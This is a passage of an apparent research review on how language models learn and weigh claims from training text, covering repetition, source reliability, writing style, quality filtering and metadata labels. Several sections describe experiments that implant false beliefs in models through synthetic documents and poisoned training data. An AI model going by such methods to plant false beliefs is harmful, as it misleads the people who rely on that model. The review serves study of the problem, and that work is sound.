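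More repetition partly compensated for low plausibility. Belief in the false claims usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and for the extreme claims it kept rising with more. With training length fixed, replacing most of the 40,000 documents with repeated copies of a smaller set did not weaken belief in the more plausible claims. For one extreme claim, however, using only 2,000 different documents lowered belief from 80% to 50%, so Chang and colleagues' finding that copies and paraphrases have similar effects for invented subjects may not extend to claims that contradict what a model has already learned.

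Variety had an even clearer effect on whether models internalised a claim. Training on paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the team asked direct questions, but much worse on tests of the claim's consequences. This could explain much of the gap that Tian and Rizoiu found between answers and decisions, because their training text repeated a few short sentence patterns.

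Studies disagree about whether well-known facts are harder to displace. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted most towards the false answer, while specialised ones were fairly stable. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) found that training on false claims caused 54.6% more retrieval errors on rarely mentioned facts than on dominant topics. The outcome may depend on the false answer as much as on the fact. The false answer "ball" is a common word that fits naturally into a sentence about hockey, so a model may learn it more easily than an unfamiliar chemistry term.

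### The same claim from a different source

Most of these experiments vary how often a claim appears but not its source. Churina and colleagues wrote both the true and the false answers in every style, so academic prose was no more accurate than forum posts. The corrected bushfire posts in Tian and Rizoiu's study kept the form of the originals. Graf and colleagues compared three formats, including a plain one without speaker labels, and found similar effects in base models, but no format had a better record of accuracy than another. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* continues the training of a Llama model on state media, but it compares whole bodies of text that differ in content as well as in source.

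Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents so that the false claim came from well-known people and institutions, from believable invented ones, or from nobody identifiable. The three versions were equally effective at making the model believe the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the drop may have nothing to do with authority. The equal results for the three versions suggest that a respected name adds little to a claim that thousands of documents already support. They don't show how much a respected name would help a claim that most documents contradict, because all the new documents agreed. With 40,000 of them, belief in many of the claims may also have been too strong for a better source to raise it.

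The press report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes a stronger test from the study *Negation Neglect*. Models trained on documents about false events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres, came to believe them even when the documents were presented as fiction or as the work of a debunked conspiracy website. When the documents also named the real winner, average belief across six such claims was still 39.9%. The models thus learned a source's claims despite a warning about the source, which is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to discount unreliable writers. However, a label calling a website unreliable is different from a record of errors that a model could discover for itself.

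## Fine-tuning on sources that differ in reliability or style

A model can learn how reliable a source is only if its training text contains something to check the source against. The web has plenty of such material, but researchers don't control it. Three groups have therefore fine-tuned existing models on small training sets they wrote themselves, in which two kinds of source differ in accuracy or style. In most of their experiments, other text in the set shows which kind to believe.

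All three groups trained their models with ordinary next-word prediction, so nothing rewarded a model for true statements. They also used equal numbers of statements from the two sources on the topics they tested. A model that relied only on claim frequency would show no preference between the sources, so any preference must come from something else.

### Two news sources and sixty chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, studied whether a model can learn facts about itself from its training text and use them later. That text contains outdated, mistaken and dishonest claims about AI systems, so a model would first have to learn that Wikipedia, say, is a better guide than the message board 4chan. One of their experiments tests this on a small scale with sixty invented chatbots, each of which performs a particular task:

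1. For every chatbot, the training text contains a description that opens with the name "TechNews" and a conflicting one that opens with "BusinessNews".
2. For forty of the chatbots, the text also contains descriptions without a source, which agree with one of the two.
3. The reliability of TechNews is the share of these unattributed descriptions that agree with it. The team set this share at 100%, 90%, 75% or 50%, and BusinessNews got the remainder.
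4. After training, the team asked the model what the other twenty chatbots do. The model had read only the two conflicting reports about them.

The model was the 175-billion-parameter base GPT-3, and the results are averages over five training runs. The table's middle column shows the probability that would minimise the next-word loss on an unattributed description of a test chatbot, given how often such descriptions agree with TechNews.

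| Reliability of TechNews | Best prediction for TechNews's version | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The number of claims about the test chatbots can't explain the first three rows, because the two sources described those chatbots equally often. GPT-3 must have used TechNews's record on the other forty chatbots, so the result fits truthful-source inference.

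However, source imitation explains it just as well. The unattributed descriptions act as a third source that usually agrees with TechNews, and the test prompts had no source either. The next-word loss rewards a model for repeating TechNews's claims in unattributed text, so a model that has learned this pattern will also repeat them when a prompt names no source. On the web, the writing that most resembles a neutral prompt may come from the same forums that spread a myth, and a model that learned to continue that writing would repeat the myth.

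The figures also don't show how strongly GPT-3 favoured TechNews. A model that assigned TechNews's version a probability of 75% and always gave the more probable answer would score 100% in the third row. If GPT-3 had instead given each answer as often as the middle column suggests, it would have given BusinessNews's version about one time in ten in the second row, but it never did.

In the last row, neither source was better, so 60% is just the share of answers that matched TechNews. The excess over 50% may be chance, or GPT-3 may have started with a slight bias toward a technology publication on the subject of chatbots. The team never made BusinessNews the better source, which would have settled this. But a bias of about ten points is far too small to explain results of 92% or more.

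The test also required only recall. In other experiments, Berglund and colleagues asked models to act as the chatbots described in their training data, for example by replying in German. This was much harder for the models than repeating the description. Early results were inconclusive when the researchers combined that task with sources of differing reliability. The recall test shows that GPT-3 learned which source to repeat, but not that it internalised what the source had said.

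### How a record changes later learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues did test internalisation, and they also tested whether a source's past record affects how much a model learns from its new statements. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages, using facts about 4,000 famous people.

In Stage 1, the model read questions and answers in which a random alias replaced each person's name. If "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, for example, the answer to what xyz did is "Queen". Separate documents contained definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. The tag, a random six-character string, stood in for a source. Definitions with one tag were always true, meaning that the answers about the alias fitted the person named, while those with the other tag were always false. A false definition might pair "abc" with Socrates when the answers about abc described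 someone who lived in the United Kingdom.

In Stage 2, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on new definitions, with new aliases and new people. A third of the definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag, and a third a tag that had not appeared in training before. The text contained no questions about these aliases, so only the tags indicated whether the definitions were true. The researchers then asked the model about the people behind the aliases and scored its answers as if every new definition were true.

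The model answered more accurately about aliases that carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over twenty runs, and each run used fresh tags, so only the tags' record in Stage 1 can explain it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though the training wasn't designed to do this. In an informal summary, they compare it to a person who learns to trust Wikipedia over 4chan and then absorbs more from Wikipedia.

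The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well during training, so it had apparently memorised them to the same degree. But it used the definitions with the reliable tag more when it answered questions. Testing only whether a model can reproduce a document would not have revealed this difference.

Unreliable definitions still had some influence. In Stage 1, the model did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition, even though ignoring the false ones would have helped it predict the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the model simply associated the alias with the wrong name because the two appear next to each other in the text.

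Unexpectedly, when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. They have no explanation for this. Stage 1 may have mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable source rather than to favor the reliable one. But when they trained on both stages' text at once, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, so the result may be an artifact of training in two stages.

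### When a good source is wrong

Few real sources are always right or always wrong. In another version of the experiment, only some of the definitions with the good tag were true, and an equal share of those with the bad tag were false. When that share was half, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed true definitions more than false ones. The tags had more effect as they became more informative. When the share was 95%, the model absorbed the few false definitions with the good tag more than the few true ones with the bad tag.

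This is the closest any of the three experiments comes to a case where other text contradicts a reliable source. The model was trained on five question-and-answer pairs about each of these aliases, and when the definition was false, all five described someone other than the person it named. A single statement from a source with a good record therefore had a lasting effect, even though more pairs contradicted it. However, the pairs were only indirect evidence, because they gave details such as nationality or century of birth and never a rival name, while the test asked for the name. The model could repeat the false name without detecting that the person didn't match those details.

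A smaller experiment suggests that a source's record stops mattering when there is enough direct evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a very small network from scratch on number puzzles, in which an alias stands for a number and each question asks whether that number is in a list. With twelve questions per alias, the network showed a weak preference for the reliable tag, so the effect doesn't depend on pretraining. With more questions per alias, the network could learn the number from the questions alone. Its accuracy on new questions easily reached 99%, and the definitions stopped making a difference in either stage.

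The effect grew with model size. Among Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this because a model can check a definition only if it knows something about the person. Llama-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models also showed the effect.

The order of the words in a definition mattered even more, and the effect was clear only when the name came last. If the alias followed the name, the model did very badly on direct questions and showed no preference on them. This fits the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". If the tag came at the end, after the alias and the name, the preference disappeared on direct questions and weakened on the others. These models process text from left to right, so a tag at the end can't affect how they predict a name that came before it. An attribution at the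 foot of an article may therefore be a much weaker source cue than the same attribution at the top.

### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One, the gradient alignment hypothesis, concerns the training process. Each training example pushes the model's internal numbers in a particular direction, called its gradient. Training on small batches tends to make the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. After stage 1, learning a definition with the reliable tag may therefore improve the model's answers about the alias more than learning one with the unreliable tag does.

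The researchers measured this before the model had seen any Stage 2 text. The gradients of reliable-tag definitions were indeed closer in direction to those of the matching questions. The distance between the gradients showed no such pattern or even the opposite one, probably because the reliable-tag gradients were larger.

Another test varied the batch size, since the tendency towards similar gradients should weaken as batches grow. The preference for the reliable tag faded with larger batches and effectively vanished when a single batch held almost the whole training set. But the models became less accurate on everything, so the loss of the preference could be part of a general failure to learn.

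The selective retrieval hypothesis is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different places, learns in Stage 1 to retrieve mainly from where the reliable ones are, and keeps doing so with new definitions. To test this, the team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it processed a question about an alias. If the model had stored which tag introduced the alias, the classifier should have been able to recover it. With the standard word order, the classifier could not identify the tag or even tell whether the alias had ever had a definition. It succeeded only when the alias came before the tag in the definition.

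So a source's reliability seems to affect the model when it learns a statement. The model probably doesn't recall the source and weigh its reliability when it answers. If pretraining works the same way, a model may be more likely to assert a claim because a reliable source made it, yet be unable to identify that source.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also discuss the possibility that Stage 1 teaches the model to read one tag as roughly "is" and the other as "is not". To check this, they skipped Stage 1 and trained a model on definitions with those words in place of the tags. The model did better on direct questions about the name when the definition used "is", but no better on questions about the person's life. A plain denial thus had only a limited effect on what the model learned, much like the warnings in *Negation Neglect*. The researchers find the "is"/"is not" interpretation helpful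 but say it would not have let them predict their results.

Each alias in Stage 2 had only one definition, so none of the new statements conflicted with each other. The experiment shows that a source's track record changes how much a model learns from its statements, but it did not test which of two conflicting statements the model would assert.

### Newspaper prose and spelling mistakes

A model may have learned during pretraining that some writing styles are more reliable than others, which it could not have learned about random tags. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this with 1,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, main subject of study and employer. For each comparison, the team created two versions of the person's life that disagreed on all five details, and wrote each version five times in its own style. One version might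 read like a newspaper profile, while the other began "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803".

They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on these biographies. They then gave it short, plain sentences, such as one stating the person's birthday, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two versions. The score is the percentage of sentences for which the model assigned a higher probability to the version from the named style, so 50% means no preference. The table separates birth dates from the other four details.

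| Comparison (score for the style named first) | Birth dates | Average of the other four details | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports over novels | 75.5% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Newspapers over social media | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Scientific reports over social media | 76.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
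| Newspapers over scientific reports | 48.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novels | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.2% |

The model favoured both formal styles over both informal ones and showed no clear preference within either pair. Every version appeared equally often in the training data, so frequency matching predicts 50% in every comparison. The overall preference is modest, however, and birth dates account for much of it. For employers, the model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version only 55% of the time. The scores also show only which version the model preferred, not how strongly.

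Li and colleagues considered whether the plain test sentences resembled newspaper prose more than fiction. When they rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the newspaper version was still preferred over the novel version 64.8% of the time, and they concluded that the style of the test has no significant effect. Although the average stayed steady, the preference for the newspaper version fell from 80.1% to 57.0% on birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% on subjects of study. The wording of the test evidently affects which version is preferred on particular details, even if it doesn't explain the general preference for newspapers.

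Other models showed the same preference. Pythia-6.9B preferred newspapers to social media 77.3% of the time, and the preference was stronger in larger Pythia models. Two Chinese models trained on Chinese versions of the biographies preferred newspapers 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. When Li and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 ten conflicting versions of each biography in ten styles, it tended to favour textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia.

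Trust is one possible reason. Another is that formal prose may be easier to learn from, because it states a fact in familiar words instead of placing it in a story. In a separate test without conflicts, the model learned facts faster from newspapers and scientific reports than from the informal styles, and faster from well-spelled text than from misspelled text. The results for birth dates also fit this explanation. A date had 67,200 possible values in this data set, while every other detail had only 100, so dates were the hardest to memorise and should benefit most from a style that makes learning easier.

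### The consistency hypothesis

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, the consistency hypothesis. It holds that a model learns which features of a text are associated with agreement with the rest of the training data, then gives more weight to new texts that have those features. On this account, newspapers gained their advantage during pretraining because their contents tend to match other documents, while the contents of novels often don't.

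To test this, they built a preference from nothing. They put invented newspaper names, divided into groups A and B, at the start of otherwise ordinary biographies. The training text then contained two sets of people:

- For some people, the text had one biography from a group A newspaper, a conflicting one from a group B newspaper, and several biographies with no source, which supported one version or the other in a fixed ratio.
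- For the remaining people, it had only the two conflicting biographies, one from each group. The researchers tested the model on these people.

The design closely resembles that of Berglund and colleagues. When the unattributed biographies supported the two groups equally, the model showed almost no preference on the test people. As support shifted towards group A, the model increasingly favoured group A's version, even for people with no third document. With support at nine to one, the preference took about ten passes through the training text to develop fully.

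The chatbot experiment varied how often a source was right. TechNews at 75% reliability, for example, was wrong about a quarter of the checkable chatbots. Li and colleagues' experiment instead varied the size of the majority that supported group A. Group A had majority support on every checkable person, so the model was responding to the size of the majority, not to how often group A sided with it.

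The model could also learn a less obvious cue. In another version, every biography came from "Global News", and the sources differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. The model again came to prefer the volumes that had more support. It must have somehow grouped the numbers by size, since no single name marked the better source.

As with the random tags, the position of the newspaper's name mattered. When the name was at the start of a biography, the model's internal activity was similar for newspapers in the same group and different between groups. When Li and colleagues moved the name to the end, the activity no longer differed by group.

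They then applied the method to LLaMA-2's existing preference for newspapers over novels. When they added people whose unattributed biographies supported the newspaper's version and the novel's version equally, the preference disappeared. When nine in ten of these biographies supported the novel's version, the model came to prefer novels.

This counts against the idea that newspaper prose is merely easier to learn from. Newspaper prose would have been just as easy to learn from with balanced support, so the preference should have survived. The result doesn't show how the preference arose, because a small fine-tuning set can override a preference whatever its origin, and Li and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the experiment in pretraining. It does show that such a preference is easy to change, at least when a model is fine-tuned on a concentrated set of new examples.

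Slocum and colleagues reached a compatible result. Prompted by the work on random tags, they tried attributing false claims to famous institutions, but this made no difference. They also started with poor documents that had obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names, and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the false story, or having them state it more directly, strengthened the model's belief considerably. Making them look more realistic helped much less. Looking respectable seems to matter less than agreeing with the other text, though every document added in that study supported the false story.

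### Reliability learned from a majority

In each of these experiments, a source is reliable if it agrees with the rest of the data. TechNews was reliable because unattributed descriptions repeated its claims, and group A because more biographies agreed with it. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study, the reliability of the tags depended partly on facts Pythia had already learned from text, such as that Cleopatra was a queen. The models learned which source other documents supported, and favored that source's claims when competing claims appeared equally often.

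Reliability therefore depends partly on frequency, because a source's record summarizes counts across many claims. The models in these experiments did more than count how often a single claim appeared, since they applied a source's record to claims that counting could not settle. But they would have favored an unreliable source just as readily if most of the other documents had repeated its false claims. Truth-discovery algorithms have the same weakness when they start with equal trust in every source.

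In the knuckle-cracking example, whether a model learns to treat the reference works as reliable depends on the rest of the collection. If they agree with most other text about chemistry, geography and history, the model could learn to do so even on a medical question where forum posts outnumber them. If the model instead learns reliability separately for each subject, and most text about minor ailments repeats folk beliefs, the reference works will seem unreliable on the questions where they are right. Forum posts also have an advantage if they make up most of the collection, because agreeing with the rest of the data then largely means agreeing with other forum posts.

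Krasheninnikov and colleagues hope that developers could use the effect against misinformation by teaching a model which sources to believe. But they warn that a widespread conspiracy theory or common misunderstanding could seem well enough supported to make its own sources look reliable. A coherent falsehood that many documents repeat would be especially likely to do this, since each document would confirm the others.

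It is also uncertain how far models apply a source's record of reliability on one subject to its claims about another. Berglund and colleagues tested only descriptions of chatbots, and Li and colleagues tested only biographies, so in each study the evidence about a source and the test claims were of the same kind. Joshi and colleagues' small networks applied an agent's record to a new arithmetic operation, but only when the other agents were consistently truthful or untruthful across operations.

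More importantly, none of the three experiments tested claims on which the more reliable source was in the minority. The chatbot experiment had the data to do so. At 75% reliability, the unattributed descriptions agreed with BusinessNews rather than TechNews on about ten of the forty chatbots, so TechNews was outnumbered there despite its better record. Berglund and colleagues did not report what GPT-3 said about those ten. Even those answers would be hard to interpret, because GPT-3 could have recited the unattributed description, which looked just like the answer to a neutral prompt. A fair test would also need to attribute the majority's claims to a source.

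A search for training studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that sets a reliable minority of sources against an unreliable majority making the same false claim. Several recent experiments include part of this design. Krestnikov put true answers in the minority but gave the documents no sources. Pham and colleagues trained models on conflicting biographies, but neither version's author was more reliable. In the data of Ravfogel and colleagues, a false statement is good evidence that the next one may be false too, but false statements are rare and random.

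*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) found that trained models favour some sources over others even when told not to, and calls for research into how pretraining and fine-tuning produce such preferences. Direct comparisons of repetition with credibility have so far dealt with claims in prompts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. Nobody has yet shown whether repetition in training text has the same effect on a preference that a model has learned from its sources' track records.

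## Source labels and extra weight for good sources in pretraining

Most developers of large models use quality weighting, which means training the model on more text from sources they consider good and less, or none, from others. A few also put a label at the top of each document, usually its web address, to identify its source. Unlike weighting, labels don't change how often each claim appears in training, so if a label changes what a model learns, claim frequency can't be the reason.

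### The arithmetic of extra weight

A developer usually sets a sampling weight for each source, which is its share of all the text the model will read. The number of passes over the source then depends on its size:

passes = sampling weight × total training tokens / tokens in the source.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), training made an average of 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, which had about 3 billion tokens, and 0.44 passes over the filtered Common Crawl text.

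Suppose the ten reference entries on knuckle-cracking came from Wikipedia and the ninety forum posts from Common Crawl. With these weights, GPT-3 would have been trained on the correct answer about 34 times and the myth about 40 times, raising the correct answer's share from 10% to 46%. A model that only matched frequencies would then give the correct answer nearly half the time, even if it had learned nothing about either source.

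The weights also affect what kind of writer a model imitates when a prompt is vague. GPT-3's training text contained a much smaller share of news than GPT-2's. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news article, it often wrote replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. To get articles, they had to put three earlier news articles before the prompt.

### How developers weight text now

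The Allen Institute for AI describes its method in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model with public training data. For web pages, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Programs removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages, which reduced 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.
2. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics. Another scored their quality, and the team split each topic into 20 tiers by score.
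3. For each topic, the team drew a curve that set how often the model would read each tier. In the report's example, the bottom 40% of the text disappears and the model reads the top 5% seven times, the most the team allowed.

The first step already changes claim frequency. If eighty of the ninety forum posts were copies of a single post, only eleven would remain, but all ninety would remain if each poster had put the myth in their own words.

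The effect of the third step depends on how the classifier ranks each document. Suppose the developer drops the 36 lowest-scoring documents on knuckle-cracking, all of them forum posts, and shows the top ten seven times and the rest once. If the reference entries are the top ten, the correct answer appears 70 times and the myth 54 times, a 56% share for the correct answer. If ten well-written forum posts take those places instead, the correct answer appears 10 times and the myth 114 times, which reduces the correct answer's share to 8%, lower than without any weighting.

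Wikipedia got no such boost in Olmo 3. The institute had collected 3.7 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks and used 2.5 billion, which was less than one full pass and 0.04% of the training text. A collection of mathematical web pages got about four and a half passes. The team chose the proportions of topics and sources by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on a set of test questions. Accuracy on disputed claims would affect those proportions only as far as the tests measured it.

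*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a blunter use of quality tiers, in which the mixture repeats the best tiers of a web collection several times and omits the medium tier. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia changed the mixture during training, favouring variety for about the first 75% of pretraining and quality for the rest. If text seen later in training has more influence than earlier text, as it did when Churina and colleagues added false claims to existing models, this order would give the better sources more influence than their token count suggests.

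According to the survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta trained their model on more documents from the most reliable sources to make its knowledge more accurate.

*K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, treats the number of copies of a web document as a sign of quality. It counts a document with 50 copies five times, one with 500 copies eight times, and one with more than 1,000 copies ten times. *Olmo 3* also calls the number of copies a weak sign of quality, although its developers discarded that information when they removed duplicates. Under the K2-V2 scheme, a widely copied myth still gets extra weight, but far less than the raw number of copies would give it.

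Repeating good text helps only up to a point. In one comparison in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), a model's average score on a group of tests was 55.0 after one pass over its data and 49.0 after ten passes over a smaller random sample. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that the best number of repeats for a small target collection can be as high as 15 to 20, but that a larger selection of slightly worse text beats a smaller selection of the best text repeated more often. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a move away from strict filtering, partly because the most valuable text was being repeated too often. A developer can therefore make a good source's claims perhaps ten times as frequent. A myth that appears a hundred times as often as its correction would still be more common, unless the filter also removed most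 of the myth's copies.

### What quality classifiers measure

Having a large model rate every page on the web would cost too much, so developers train small classifiers to do it. Some learn from examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages. The Olmo 3 classifier learned to score text higher when it resembles chatbot conversations and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. A clear, friendly forum post that repeats the arthritis myth would resemble these examples quite closely.

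Other classifiers learn from a large model's grades. To make FineWeb-Edu, its developers had Llama-3-70B grade more than 400,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to predict the grades. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced the original collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the grading instructions for other languages. Under these instructions, a page earns points for material that suits a school curriculum and for a clear, consistent writing style, but the grader isn't told to check whether the page is right. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, ranks its documents by seven properties, which include educational value, signs of reasoning and freedom from advertising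 but not factual accuracy.

Style alone can change a page's educational score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Three educational classifiers all scored the rewritten pages higher. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, passed the usual threshold only after rewriting. The researchers didn't compare true pages with false ones, but nothing in the method suggests that false pages would gain less from the rewriting.

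The large model's grades may be part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave people the same instructions as the model and asked them to grade 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most. The people's grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tests more directly whether an older filter favors accurate sources. The researchers rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and with this many articles the test would have detected even a small difference. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces in American school newspapers, those about Trump and the presidential election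 scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food.

Gururangan and colleagues' result shows that a filter trained to recognise Wikipedia and mainstream news can give high scores to text that only reads like them. But they relied on ratings of whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes true stories, so their result doesn't show how the filter would treat two articles that disagree about a particular fact.

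Filtering could still make a model more truthful, for instance by removing the worst text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefits of such classifiers more to removing bad text than to matching the good examples more closely. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on misconceptions. They trained one 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens from RefinedWeb, a large web collection, and another of the same size on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a part of RefinedWeb selected by a classifier much like Olmo 3's.

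The model trained on the filtered text answered 75.1% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 68.6% for the other model, and its average over ten tests was 2.5 points higher. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, it scored 35.2%, compared with 36.7% for the other model. That 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, because each model was trained only once and the test has fewer than a thousand questions. The filter clearly helped with school subjects, but there was no sign that it helped with myths.

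One reason may be that quality measures often treat bad text as noise. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) include data quality in a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. They draw on a standard result for yes-or-no labels. If a fraction η of the labels is flipped at random, the data are as useful as a clean set (1 − 2η)² times the size. With 10% of the labels flipped, the equivalent clean set is 64% of the size, and a developer can compensate by collecting more data. More data doesn't correct a coherent falsehood, because every additional forum post about knuckle-cracking repeats the same error.

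### Junk text and a marker for useful text

Even after filtering, most training text contains few facts worth remembering. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested how much such text interferes with learning useful facts, and whether a label can reduce that interference.

They trained networks from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Because they generated the details at random, they could calculate how many bits a network stored. When the training data contained no junk, a network stored about one bit per parameter if it was trained on each fact 100 times, and about two bits per parameter if it was trained on each fact 1,000 times.

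Next, they made the useful biographies only one eighth of the text. The rest was junk, biographies drawn from a set of 100 million people, so large that any one person would rarely appear even once. Training lasted eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times. The table compares how much useful information the network stored with how much it stored after 100 exposures without junk.

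| Other seven eighths of the text | Readings of each useful fact | Useful information stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | about 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | about 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | about 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | no loss |
| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | about 1/2 |
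| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | no loss |

A network that could have stored 100 million bits of useful facts stored only about 5 million when the training data also contained junk, even though each fact appeared just as many times. The number of times a fact appears in training is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will learn it.

Longer gaps between exposures to a fact don't explain the loss by themselves, because the gaps were just as long when the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, and that junk did no harm. Chang and colleagues inferred from forgetting that there is a threshold for how much other text can separate two exposures before the model loses the fact, but the content of that text also seems to matter. A constant supply of new facts that never recur does far more damage than familiar ones.

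The marker was a special token at the start of every useful biography. With it, the network stored half the full amount after 100 exposures, instead of a twentieth. The network received no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting Wikipedia's domain name before each Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can learn on its own which domains are rich in knowledge.

But these results concern storage, and they don't show which of two conflicting claims a model would assert. The researchers did not design the junk text to contradict the useful biographies, and it was no less true, since both described invented people with random details. The useful text differed only in repeating its facts, so the network learned to use the marker as a sign of facts that recur. It would therefore learn to favor a forum that repeats the same few myths as readily as an encyclopedia.

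### Web addresses during training

Gao and colleagues tried labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name at the top of every document. They calculated the loss only on the document itself, so the model could use the label but wasn't trained to predict it. In the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, the documents had no labels.

The cooldown lets the model work without labels afterwards. On ten tests without labels, a model that had them throughout training averaged 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for a model with ordinary training. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7%. The model with labels and a cooldown reached that score with 160 billion tokens of training text, a third less than the 240 billion an ordinary model needed.

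Gao and colleagues also put a web address before each test question, without giving the model any worked examples. One address belonged to 4chan, the message board, and the other to Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Address before the question | Easy school science | Hard school science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
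| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

This looks like source imitation. The model could answer 60.9% of the common-sense questions correctly, but did so only when the address suggested a site that gets such questions right. But a trivia site's address also suggests a quiz format, which may help as much as the site's accuracy. The differences for 4chan are small, and most of the tests have about 1,000 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

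None of these four tests is about popular myths. TruthfulQA was among the ten tests in the main comparison, and there the labels had no consistent effect when the prompt contained no address.

| Parameters | Training text | Score with ordinary training | Score with labels and cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
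| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |

The labels helped all three models with 1.6 billion parameters and none of the others. Scores at this size are also hard to interpret. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM scored 39.1% after a tenth of its training but only 35.2% at the end, even though it had learned more about nearly everything else.

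When Gao and colleagues put the address of an invented fact-checking site before the TruthfulQA questions, the labelled model's score rose from 38.5% to 40.1%. The ordinary model's score rose by about as much, from 35.2% to 37.1%. Ordinary web text contains many web addresses, so a model may learn something about them without special training.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the faster learning. A model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggested. Or the labels may help the model organise its training text without it learning which groups of documents are better.

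They replaced each domain name with a random string, which worked equally well. The model therefore didn't need to recognise the name "Wikipedia", just as random tags were enough to mark reliable sources in fine-tuning. Both explanations are consistent with this result. They also tried a short description of the document, such as "technology leader biography", and the average barely changed, at 56.6%. Such a description is a much weaker guide to a writer's accuracy than a site's name, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

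### Which labels help

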